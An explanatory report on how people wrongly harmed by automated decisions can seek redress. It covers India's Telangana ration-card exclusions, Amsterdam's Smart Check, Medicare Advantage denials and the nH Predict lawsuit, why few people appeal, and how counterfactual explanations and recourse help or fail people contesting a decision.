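# Redress and Error Correction for People Harmed by AI Decisions

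## What counts as redress for an AI decision?

Public bodies and companies use software to decide who receives a benefit, a loan or a job interview, and some of those decisions are wrong. Redress means putting a wrong decision right by reversing it, restoring what the person lost, paying compensation, apologising or preventing a repetition. People can seek it through channels such as internal appeals, ombudsmen (independent officials who investigate complaints), tribunals, courts and compensation schemes. Most of these channels are older than machine learning, and their designers had human officials in mind.

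An AI decision is a decision about a person that an automated system makes, or that rests substantially on the system's output. Amnesty International (2024) calls the first kind automated and the second semi-automated. Semi-automated decisions matter because many fields formally require a human in the process. The affected person is the one the decision is about. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines this role in much the same way. The deployer uses the system to make decisions. A harmful conversation with a chatbot may justify a claim for damages, but it falls outside this definition because it involves no decision about a person that could be reversed.

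### One refused claim

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad, India, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with twelve relatives. Her case comes from the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. In 2021 the state of Telangana refused her a food security card, which entitles poor families to rice at one rupee a kilogram instead of about 40, saying her household owned a car. The state's profiling system, Samagra Vedika, had matched her husband, Syed Ali, who had pulled a rickshaw, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali.

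Samagra Vedika combines records from as many as 30 government databases, which spell the same name in different ways. Amnesty International explains that software of this type compares pairs of records, uses machine learning to score how likely each pair is to describe the same person, and then groups the records that appear to match. The system then applies a simple rule to the grouped records, under which a family with a four-wheeled vehicle is ineligible. A company, Posidex Technologies, provided the software, and the state government deployed it. Amnesty tried to audit the software but could not get access, so the exact scoring method remains unknown.

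Redress in a case like this involves five tasks, the first of which is revealing the error. The state cancelled Bee's earlier card in 2016 and then left her renewal application undecided for four years. The eventual rejection at least mentioned a car, a claim she could recognise as false. Many others were told less. Between 2014 and 2019 Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and turned down 142,086 new applications without notice.

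Proving an error does not undo a decision unless someone with authority is willing to decide again. Bee had to investigate the error herself. With help from ASEEM, a local non-profit, she traced the car's registration number and found its real owner. The officials agreed that the system had made a mistake but still refused her the card, saying the family's income was too high, which the journalists report was untrue.

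The fourth task is repairing the consequences. The household was entitled to up to 12 kilograms of rice, so each full allotment it missed cost about 470 rupees at market prices, and a new card would not have returned that money. Maher Bee, another woman whom the system had wrongly linked to a car, went to the Telangana High Court, which found in November 2023 that she was eligible whenever the state next issued cards. The finding did not compensate her for the food she had already bought at full price.

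The last task is to correct the system, which affected far more than one family. S Q Masood, an activist with ASEEM, challenged the mass cancellations, but the High Court dismissed his petition because the pandemic lockdown had ended. On appeal, the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under directives from 2016 (*S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana*, 2022). By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications for verification, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed.

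That percentage is a reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that a review overturns. It is not the error rate of all the cancellations, because the state received only about one application for every four cancelled cards and was reviewing its own decisions. An approval also does not show what had gone wrong, since the state told the court that it applied 17 parameters before cancelling a card, according to Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* (a lakh is 100,000).

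South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that the state still relied on Samagra Vedika when it invited new applications. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official responsible for information technology, told the outlet that the algorithm filtered out up to 95 percent of spurious applications and that Al Jazeera had found a single wrongly excluded applicant. Even if the 95 percent figure is right, it measures how well the system catches ineligible people and doesn't show how many eligible families it shuts out. A systemic error is a fault in data, model, rule or procedure that produces many wrong decisions of the same kind. Bee could have won her own case without getting this kind of error fixed.

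### Contestation and recourse

Bee argued that a past decision was wrong and asked the state to revoke it, which is called contestation. Computer scientists have paid far more attention to recourse, in which a person changes their own circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. Recourse advice for Bee would have been to get rid of the car. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) write in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that recourse assumes the decision was valid, while contestation starts from the presumption that it may not have been.

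The meaning of "recourse" is not settled. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) quotes a definition of it as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions", which would also cover much of contestation. The narrower sense is more useful here because recourse and contestation also put people in different positions. Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that recourse is cooperative while contestation is adversarial, because an institution that helps someone find its mistake may lose trust or face liability.

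Huang and Grote also separate two standards of evidence. Information that shows a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review, but overturning the decision may require more. The registration record that Bee produced plainly met the lower standard. It should also have met the higher one on the question of the car, but her officials moved to another question.

### Four sources of error

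Freiesleben and colleagues describe a deployer that wants to know something it cannot observe, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. The deployer has recorded data about the applicant, x̃, and a model that uses the data to estimate the probability of repayment, p̂(x̃). It approves the loan if p̂(x̃) is greater than a chosen threshold, τ. By its own standard, the deployer should decide using the true data, x, and the true probability, p(x). A decision can therefore be wrong because x̃ differs from x or because p̂ differs from p. This account takes the deployer's own norms as given, so it leaves out cases where the rule contradicts the law or an official misuses a good output.

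If a decision used wrong data about a person, the deployer should correct the record and run the model again. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that if the corrected data reverses the decision, the deployer should accept the new result, because rejecting it would mean questioning the model it chose to rely on. Bee's case is slightly more complicated because the two men's records may each have been accurate, and the matching software created the false one by joining them. Correcting her file would fix her claim, but the software could still wrongly join other people's records.

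When the model itself predicts badly, the deployer has to retrain or withdraw it and reassess the people it scored, because correcting one applicant's file doesn't fix the model. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for closer investigation. In a live pilot in 2023, it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that warranted scrutiny, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An individual can sometimes successfully challenge a bad prediction with evidence the model never considered, as when a student accused of cheating produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts.

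A rule that misstates the law is wrong for everyone it applies to, however accurate their data. In the Telangana litigation, Masood's lawyer argued that the state had cancelled cards over wrong entries for Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, although the national government did not insist on Aadhaar for subsidised grain. That argument, which is not a court finding, illustrates this kind of error. The best-known example is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued welfare debts based on averages of people's annual income. Correcting such an error means changing the rule and reopening every decision that depended on it, rather than asking each person to prove an individual mistake.

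The remaining source of error is a correct output that someone applies wrongly. The City of Amsterdam states in the Dutch Algorithm Register that Smart Check labels an application "research-worthy" or not, and that an employee then checks the label. An employee who took the label as proof of fraud would reach a wrong decision even if the model had worked as designed. Huang and Grote make the same point about good predictions in general, and add that human discretion can also keep a bad prediction from leading to a bad decision. The case needs a new decision by someone who understands what the output means, and the office may need different instructions, but retraining the model would not help. Telangana's instructions were poor in this respect because officials had to give reasons and evidence to depart from the system's finding, but not to accept it.

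Much of the evidence on redress concerns simple automation. Robodebt used arithmetic, and the welfare registries in Serbia and Jordan that Amnesty International compares with Samagra Vedika had no machine learning. Many lessons from such cases also apply to learned models, including what happens when people get no notice, must prove their innocence, or face officials who defer to the computer. The cases are less helpful for diagnosing errors. A lawyer can compare a fixed rule with the statute, but a learned model's faults usually appear only through testing, and the people it has wronged may have no obvious feature in common.

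### Why prevention is not enough

AI regulation has concentrated on preventing harm through risk assessments, bias tests, documentation, and the duties that the EU AI Act places on providers. These measures can reduce the number of wrong decisions, but they do not help a person who has already received one, and there are good reasons to expect that wrong decisions will always occur.

One reason is the threshold τ. A bank that rejects everyone below a certain probability of repayment knows that some of them would have repaid, and accepts those errors to avoid others. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, said in the Pulitzer Center investigation that engineers cannot reduce wrongful exclusions without risking more undetected fraud, and that a government that has paid for a fraud-detection system has an incentive to prefer the exclusions. Better testing can reduce this trade-off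 but not eliminate it.

Testing also doesn't always predict how a system will perform in use. Amsterdam did nearly everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend. The first version of Smart Check, in May 2022, was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants of non-Western nationality as applicants of Western nationality. The team reweighted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged at equal rates, and internal tests then showed a 20 percent gain in accuracy over caseworkers. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project. When the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, the gain disappeared and the model was now biased against Dutch nationals and women.

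Amsterdam prevented a good deal of harm by ending the pilot in November 2023, before the model replaced anyone. But the city went back to its caseworkers, and its own analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Applicants needed a way to challenge a mistaken investigation with or without the model. The commentary to Principle 22 of the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights likewise states that even a company with the best policies may cause harm that it did not foresee or could not prevent, and requires the company to take part in the remedy.

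Having a right to redress is still some distance from getting it. A claimant has to pass through four steps, though not always in a fixed order:

1. Start the process, which requires knowing that an AI system was involved and that it caused harm.
2. Find the right avenue, whether an internal complaint, an ombudsman, a regulator or a court.
3. Collect evidence that supports the claim and connects the harm to whoever is responsible.
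4. Receive the outcome, and then accept it, appeal or try elsewhere.

Telangana put an obstacle at every one of these. It cancelled cards without notice. When Masood asked how accurate the system was, the civil supplies department pointed to the information technology department, and the vendor gave him no satisfactory answer. The state refused to release the source code to journalists because the company had "rights over" it. Bee received a new reason for refusal after she won the argument about the car. Someone with less help than she had could have dropped out at any of these points, leaving the wrong decision in force.

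### A yardstick for complaint channels

Principle 31 of the United Nations Guiding Principles contains eight criteria for judging a grievance mechanism, meaning any regular process outside the courts through which people can raise a complaint and seek a remedy. They grew out of five pilot projects, described in the UN Human Rights Council's *Piloting principles for effective company stakeholders grievance mechanisms* (2011). In plain terms, a mechanism should be:

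- **Legitimate:** its intended users trust it, and those who run it answer for its fairness.
- **Accessible:** people know that it exists and get help with barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisal.
- **Predictable:** the steps, likely timing and possible outcomes are clear in advance.
- **Equitable:** complainants can get the information, advice and expertise they need to argue on fair terms.
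- **Transparent:** the parties hear how their case is progressing, and outsiders can see how the mechanism performs.
- **Rights-compatible:** the outcomes respect internationally recognised human rights.
- **A source of continuous learning:** the operators use patterns in complaints to prevent further harm.
- **Based on engagement and dialogue:** the operators consult users about its design and try to resolve complaints by talking.

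The last criterion applies only to mechanisms that companies help to run, while the other seven also cover state bodies such as ombudsmen. The Principles deal with harm connected to business, so applying them to a welfare office that makes its own decisions is a natural extension of their scope.

A more serious limitation is that the criteria mostly concern procedure. An appeals office could publish its deadlines, answer every letter and consult its users, yet seldom give anyone their money back. The rights-compatibility criterion bears most directly on results. It is best read with Principle 25, whose commentary lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, sanctions and guarantees of non-repetition as possible remedies. For Bee, restitution would have meant getting back her card and the value of the rice her family had gone without, but in January 2024, more than seven years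 after the state cancelled the card, she had neither.

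## Why are so few wrong decisions challenged?

Bismillah Bee was unusual in arguing with officials at all. Most people who receive a wrong decision never contest it, and the institution that made it can easily mistake their silence for agreement. This also limits how many errors an appeals office can correct, however good its staff are.

### Where people drop out

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (1981), by William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat, is the classic account of why many injured people never seek a remedy. It covers legal disputes in general. An injured person must first recognise the injury (naming), then hold someone else responsible (blaming), and then ask them for a remedy (claiming). Many people drop out during the early steps, where no court or complaints office can count them. One of the paper's examples is people living downwind of a nuclear test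 site, some of whom have cancer and do not know it.

Software adds an obstacle before people can name a harm, because they may not know that anyone made a decision about them. When Telangana cancelled ration cards without notice, families did not know they had anything to dispute until they next tried to use their cards. If a screening program ranks a job applicant near the bottom, the applicant may hear nothing, as many applicants do. Other people know about the decision but not that software was involved, so they have no reason to ask what data the software used.

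Naming also fails when people assume the decision is right. Bee could recognise a false statement because she knew her family had no car, but an applicant with a wrong credit score may have none to recognise, since nobody knows their own probability of repaying a loan.

To blame someone for a wrong decision, a person has to be able to tell who was responsible. If a company builds the model, one department supplies the data and a caseworker in another signs the letter, each can point to the others, as Telangana's departments did when S Q Masood asked how accurate their system was.

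Appealing a decision is a burden even when it is free. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs, compliance costs and psychological costs. For an appeal, these are the effort of finding out how to appeal, the time and money spent on forms and evidence, and the stress or stigma of the process. Herd and Moynihan argue that such burdens fall hardest on people with the fewest resources, who often need the benefit most.

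A person weighing these costs will appeal only if p × B is greater than C, where p is their estimated chance of success, B is what they would win and C is their total cost. Suppose a benefits office wrongly withholds 40 euros from each of 50,000 people, and an appeal takes a day. Almost everyone will sensibly decide not to appeal, and the office will keep nearly 2 million euros. Most people also don't know how often appeals succeed, so their estimate of p may be much too low.

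### How many errors appeals correct

The effect of all this dropping out follows from a short formula:

share of errors corrected = share of wrong decisions that people appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

An office might make 100,000 adverse decisions, of which 5 percent, or 5,000, are wrong. If 12 percent of the people it wronged appeal, it receives 600 such appeals. If 80 percent of those succeed, the office corrects 480 errors and leaves 4,520 in place. Perfect reviewers would correct only 600, so better review cannot make up for a low appeal rate.

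The 80 percent reversal rate sounds alarming, but it says very little about how often the office is wrong. A second office could produce exactly the same appeal statistics while making ten times as many errors:

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of wrong decisions appealed | 12% | 1.2% |
| Appeals | 600 | 600 |
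| Successful appeals | 480 | 480 |
| Share of errors corrected | 9.6% | 0.96% |

For simplicity, the table assumes that only wronged people appeal. In practice, some people appeal correct decisions, and people with strong evidence or a good adviser are more likely to appeal than others, so appellants are never a random sample. A reversal does not always reveal an error, because a reviewer may allow an appeal based on a document from the claimant that the first official never had.

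### Denials in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance provides unusually good figures on how people respond to denials. Medicare is the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, and private insurers run a version of it called Medicare Advantage. These insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, covers all of these decisions, whether or not software played a part. Its figures therefore apply to denials in general and do not measure the performance of AI.

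Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7 percent, according to a summary of the same analysis in the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and 80.7 percent of those appeals wholly or partly succeeded. That comes to about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 full or partial reversals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million or so denials.

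The reversals amount to 9.3 percent of all denials. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3 percent, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 97.8 percent, if all of them were wrong. The real figure is surely well below the top of that range, but the appeal statistics cannot show where it is. To estimate it, an auditor would have to re-examine a random sample of the unappealed denials.

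The appeal rate rose from 7.5 percent in 2019 to 11.7 percent in 2023, and KFF found almost no change in 2024. The denial rate grew in 2024 from the 6.4 percent given in the American Hospital Association's *KFF: MA insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorization determinations in 2023* (2025), so about 800,000 more denials went unappealed than in 2023. Appeal rates are low outside private insurance too. In traditional Medicare, people appealed only 6.4 percent of denied requests in 2022.

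### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, concerns a prediction tool and the appeals that followed its use. Gene Lokken, a Medicare Advantage member from Wisconsin, entered the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped covering his care after a period of physical therapy, and appeals on his behalf failed. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

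The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, used a model called nH Predict to decide how long to pay for care after a hospital stay. The model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. According to the complaint, managers told staff to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the projected days and disciplined those who did not. Patients who asked for their nH Predict reports were allegedly told that the information was proprietary.

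The complaint's two most quotable numbers are weaker than they look. Its "90% error rate" for nH Predict is a reversal rate, based on an allegation that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed on appeal. Its claim that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal cites a KFF study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces in 2021, a different kind of insurance. The plaintiffs' broader argument, that an insurer can profit from wrong denials because few people appeal, does not depend on either number, since the 11.5 percent appeal rate across Medicare Advantage would also support it.

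The plaintiffs make more troubling allegations about what happens to people who do appeal. They say that when a patient wins an appeal, UnitedHealth issues a new denial, so the patient has to start again. They also say that it pays the few claims that get close to the end of the appeals process, which stops them from reaching a court.

Medicare patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had done so. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement because, if the allegations were true, it would be virtually impossible for any claim to get through all four levels. He also held that federal Medicare law overrode five of the plaintiffs' seven claims. The other two are contract claims that depend on whether UnitedHealth went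 against its written statement that clinical staff and physicians make its coverage decisions.

UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing. A spokesperson for Optum, another part of the group, told the trade publication Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*) that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need and is not used to make coverage decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group rejects almost every substantive allegation, including the claims about repeated denials.

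Three years of litigation have established little about the central dispute. UnitedHealth dates its first use of nH Predict to July 2019. The same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts a Senate investigation's finding that the company's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and the model. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the additional denials were wrong or that the model caused them. The order left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to disclose how the model works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, but did not require the company to hand over its data, rules or source code.

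The case is still in pretrial stages in late 2026. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the court gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to seek class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may change, since the court extended a deadline for expert evidence in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September and asked the parties to propose other changes. As of mid-October, the docket kept by Georgetown Law listed no class certification ruling or judgment.

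### How organisations resist challenges

The tactics alleged against UnitedHealth have parallels elsewhere. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI. The researchers selected these from 87 candidates found in an incident database, earlier academic studies and news reports, then coded who complained, how the organisation responded and what came of it. The cases include copyright claims and protests against data centres as well as decisions about individuals, and some involve fairly simple scoring formulas.

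They found six kinds of response, several of which stop people at the steps Felstiner, Abel and Sarat described. Organisations that deny or play down the harm make naming harder. When Arkansas used a scoring tool to set hours of home care for disabled and elderly people, nearly half had their hours cut sharply, but state officials stressed that some people had gained hours.

Organisations can make blame harder to assign by denying responsibility. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that employers made the hiring decisions. A court rejected its attempt to avoid discrimination law on that ground, but the case was unresolved when Pi and colleagues wrote. Other organisations defend the algorithm by blaming the people who used it. When a pregnant woman was arrested after a false facial recognition match, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative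 work". He may well have been right, but his explanation also drew attention away from the software.

The remaining responses make claims more expensive or less effective. Idaho said its formula for setting disability budgets was a trade secret. Arkansas argued unsuccessfully that recipients had to finish the state's own appeals before going to court. Organisations also make limited concessions and then delay. Arkansas restored benefits to individual claimants while resisting an audit of its tool. Idaho agreed to replace its formula in a 2017 settlement, but a court found the state in contempt in March 2025 because it still had not complied.

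Pi and colleagues identify five factors that influence the outcome of a challenge: whether people can trace a tangible harm to someone, whether they form a visible coalition, how burdensome compliance would be for the organisation and what alternatives it has, whether anyone can enforce a decision, and how the complainants frame the problem. Strength in one factor does not make up for weakness in another. Britain dropped its algorithm for A-level grades within days in 2020 because the harm was obvious and it could use teachers' assessments instead. In São Paulo, opponents of facial recognition on the metro had publicity and organised support, but the authorities had already invested in the system and defended it as a public safety measure.

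These cases are good evidence of what organisations do, but not of how often they do it. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so they could find only disputes that had attracted a lawsuit, a campaign or press coverage. They missed complaints that organisations resolved quietly, as well as the much larger number that people abandoned or never made.

### Appeals written by AI

Language models can make claiming easier. Services such as Claimable and Fight Health Insurance draft an appeal from details of the denial and the patient's medical history, work that might otherwise take a patient or doctor hours. In the earlier inequality, they lower C and perhaps raise p.

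There is reasonable evidence that people use AI to complain and that it helps them. For *Large Language Models Can Enhance Persuasion Through Linguistic Feature Alignment* (2024), Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI-text detector on more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Likely AI use rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, and complaints that showed signs of it were more likely to win relief from the financial company. People who use AI may differ from other complainants in ways that also help them win, but Shin and Kim's experiments suggested that the wording itself made complaints more persuasive. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 18 percent of the text in such complaints was AI-assisted by late 2024.

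Neither study shows that more people complain. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a letter might otherwise have written it by hand. The Medicare Advantage appeal rate did not rise between 2023 and 2024, although dedicated appeal tools were new then and later figures could differ. A drafting tool also can't help people who don't know about the decision or who think it is correct, and they may well be the majority.

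The office from the earlier example illustrates the worry about overload. Suppose easier drafting doubles the appeal rate among the 5,000 people it wronged, to 24 percent, and also leads 5 percent of the 95,000 people with correct decisions to appeal. The office would then receive 5,950 appeals instead of 600. If it could review them all as well as before, it would correct 960 errors, twice as many, but its reversal rate would fall from 80 percent to 16 percent. A manager looking only at the reversal rate might conclude that most appeals were a waste of time. If the office could not keep up, people with good cases would wait longer behind those with weak ones.

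Evidence that AI is causing a flood of weak claims is mostly anecdotal. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co.* (2025), for example, a man used ChatGPT to prepare a hopeless claim to Australia's Fair Work Commission more than two years after leaving his job, and the Commission refused to let it proceed. Bulk filing by claims companies is a better precedent. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, began charging professional representatives £250 a case in April 2025, after they had submitted large numbers of poorly supported complaints. It exempted each representative's first ten cases a year and kept the service free for consumers who file their own complaints. That is a sensible model for AI-written appeals, because charging everyone would bring back the cost that AI tools remove.

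### Who should do the work

This supports an objection to relying on individual rights at all. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such rights well. A right to appeal requires the person whom the institution has wronged to find the institution's mistake, often while ill or short of money. It also helps the most capable claimants first. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs add that winning an appeal doesn't change the process that produced the denial.

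The objection holds when people are given only an appeal form, but a legal system can take much of the work off the person harmed. A duty to give notice puts the first step on the institution, which already knows it made a decision and what software it used. Representation makes the later steps easier and brings in people who know how often appeals succeed. A collective claim combines losses that are too small for anyone to pursue alone, such as the 40 euros in the earlier example. An institution can also reverse its errors without waiting for a claim, so that correction doesn't depend on how many people appeal.

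Representation and collective action have produced results that individual appeals probably could not have. A teachers' federation in Houston sued over a proprietary algorithm that scored its members' performance, and in a 2017 settlement the school district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they had no way to challenge. Legal aid groups in Arkansas won damages and detailed explanations of future cuts in care. Pi and colleagues note that the Houston teachers and the claimants in Idaho did well by arguing that they had been denied a fair procedure, so they did not have to prove that a secret formula was inaccurate.

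These routes are slow. The Idaho lawsuit began in 2012, and the state had still not fully carried out the settlement in 2026. In the UnitedHealth case, Carol Clemens, Frank Chester Perry and William Hull were plaintiffs in April 2024. By September 2026 all three had died and their estates had replaced them, with the earliest likely trial still more than a year away.

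## What does a person need to know to contest a decision?

A person who appeals a decision has to say what was wrong with it. The explanation that comes with a refusal often does not help them do that, even when it is clear and true.

### Three questions about one refusal

Suppose Ana applies for a loan, and her bank scores her with this formula:

score = −20 + income − 2 × debt − 6 × default

Income and debt are in thousands of euros. Default is 1 if the applicant's file shows that she has ever failed to repay a loan, and 0 otherwise. The bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0. Ana's file shows an income of 34, a debt of 6 and, by mistake, the default of another woman with the same name. She scores −20 + 34 − 12 − 6 = −4, so the bank refuses her the loan.

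Ana could ask why the bank refused her, what would get her a loan next time, or whether the refusal was wrong. The bank can truthfully answer the first question by saying that her debt and credit history lowered her score. It can answer the second by telling her to pay off €2,000, which would bring her score to 0. She could get both answers and still not learn that the default in her file is someone else's, and that without it she would have scored 2 and got the loan. Conversely, an applicant who checks her file and finds it accurate may conclude that the refusal was right and still not know what to change.

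### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different in their data for the decision to change. They hoped these statements could help with all three questions. A deployer can produce them without explaining the inner workings of its model, which may contain millions of numbers that mean nothing to an applicant.

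Their method searches for the smallest change that gives the desired result:

find the x′ that minimises λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ is an altered version, f(x′) is the model's output for that version, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The weight λ sets how much it matters to reach y′, and the method raises it until the output is close enough. The last term, d(x, x′), measures how far the altered data are from the real data:

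d(x, x′) = sum over all features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A feature is one item of data, such as income. MAD_k, the feature's median absolute deviation, is the typical distance between people's values and the middle value. Dividing by it makes a change count for less when people differ widely on that feature. Measuring distance this way also tends to keep most features unchanged, which makes the explanations short.

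Ana needs 4 more points. If the MAD is 8 for income and 2 for debt, raising her income by 4 is a distance of 4/8 = 0.5, and cutting her debt by 2 is a distance of 2/2 = 1. Combining the two would give a larger distance than raising income alone, because each unit of distance adds 8 points through income and only 4 through debt. Defaults are rare, so their MAD is 0 and the formula would divide by zero. If the bank instead counts removing a default as a distance of 1, the nearest counterfactual is "If your income had been €38,000, you would have been offered the loan." This is correct, but it directs Ana to her income instead of the mistake.

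A counterfactual can expose a fault directly. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. In their five worked examples, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed the student's race to white as well as the exam score, which shows that the predictions depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

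### Algorithmic recourse

Telling Ana to earn €4,000 more is poor advice if she has no way of doing it. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limited the search to changes that a person can actually make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a is a list of changes to the person's data x, and A(x) is the set of actions open to that person. The model f returns +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A linear model approves a person when a weighted sum of their features, like Ana's score, reaches 0. The cost function measures how hard an action is. One version uses the largest percentile shift the action requires on any one feature, where each percentile is one place in a ranking of 100 typical people.

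Let i be the rise in Ana's income and r the debt she repays, both in thousands of euros. Suppose she can raise her income by at most 2, and that each thousand moves her 3 percentiles on income or 12 on debt. Nobody can undo a past default, so that feature stays fixed. The problem becomes:

minimise the larger of 3i and 12r, subject to i + 2r ≥ 4, 0 ≤ i ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ r ≤ 6

Since i cannot exceed 2, r must be at least 1 and the cost at least 12. Earning €2,000 more and repaying €1,000 achieves this minimum. Repaying debt alone would require €2,000, at a cost of 24.

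Some people have no way to succeed. An applicant with an income of 22, a debt of 1 and a default scores −6, and would still score −2 with the €2,000 raise and no debt. The method of Ustun and colleagues can prove when no solution exists. They tested models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers and found that models with nearly the same accuracy differed in how many people they left without recourse. The cause was a feature recording whether someone had ever defaulted, and they suggested replacing it with one that recorded only recent defaults.

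The restriction that makes this advice practical also keeps it from revealing Ana's error, because the search never changes the default. Huang and Grote argue more generally that the features that matter for contesting a decision, such as race or sex, tend to be ones people cannot easily change, so a single counterfactual will rarely both offer practical advice and help someone contest the decision.

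### Why a strange explanation does not prove an error

Ana might hope to show that the bank was wrong if its explanation made no sense. Freiesleben and colleagues found such a case when they trained a model on German credit data. The model refused a person who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382, even though asking for more is unlikely to make someone a safer borrower.

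They prove that an oddity of this kind shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant. In an example adapted slightly from theirs, each applicant has a true probability x of repaying, and the lender wants to approve everyone with x above 0.5. Its faulty model estimates the probability as 2x when x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses someone at 0.20 but would approve them at 0.26. The refusal is correct, although it looks arbitrary, because this person has only a 20 percent chance of repaying, and the model's mistake is to approve people at 0.26. Two other popular explanation methods, LIME and Anchors, have the same problem.

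Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence should persuade a deployer by its own standards. The most useful for Ana is proof that her data is incorrect. She needs to see her file, then rerun the model with the default removed. They call this kind of rerun "what-if" access and would let people try a limited number of inputs they choose.

Another kind, called predictive multiplicity, is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make many fairly arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. Suppose 35 of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 65 would refuse. Whichever answer is right, at least 35 models are wrong about this applicant. This is a good reason to review the case, but it does not show which answer is right. The comparison also assumes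 that the data are correct. All 100 models might refuse Ana because they all use the same false default.

The remaining kind is evidence the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional information does not make the best possible predictions less accurate on average. But the bank has no model that includes Ana's contract, so she would have to persuade someone that it matters enough to change the decision.

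### Letting people test the system

Huang and Grote define contestability narrowly, as providing information that a person can use to demand that a decision be revoked. They treat whether the institution should use the model at all as a separate question, which they call justification. The narrow definition is helpful because it gives a clear test for any explanation, which is whether the person could use it to build a case against the decision.

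A single counterfactual often fails that test. A hiring model might reject a woman of colour who would have got an interview as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her gender would not have changed the result. To rule out discrimination, someone would have to check every combination of changes. There are three combinations for two yes-or-no features and 1,023 for ten. A company that chooses which counterfactual to send can also choose one that reveals no wrongdoing.

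Huang and Grote would therefore let people put several questions of their own to the model, with help from a case worker. In their example, a health model rates a vegan as likely to suffer chronic fatigue because it has learned that vegans often lack iron. But this person has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. He could rebut the prediction only if he knew enough medicine to connect it to his disorder. For plain data errors, they recommend the much simpler step of asking people to confirm their records, which would have been enough for Ana.

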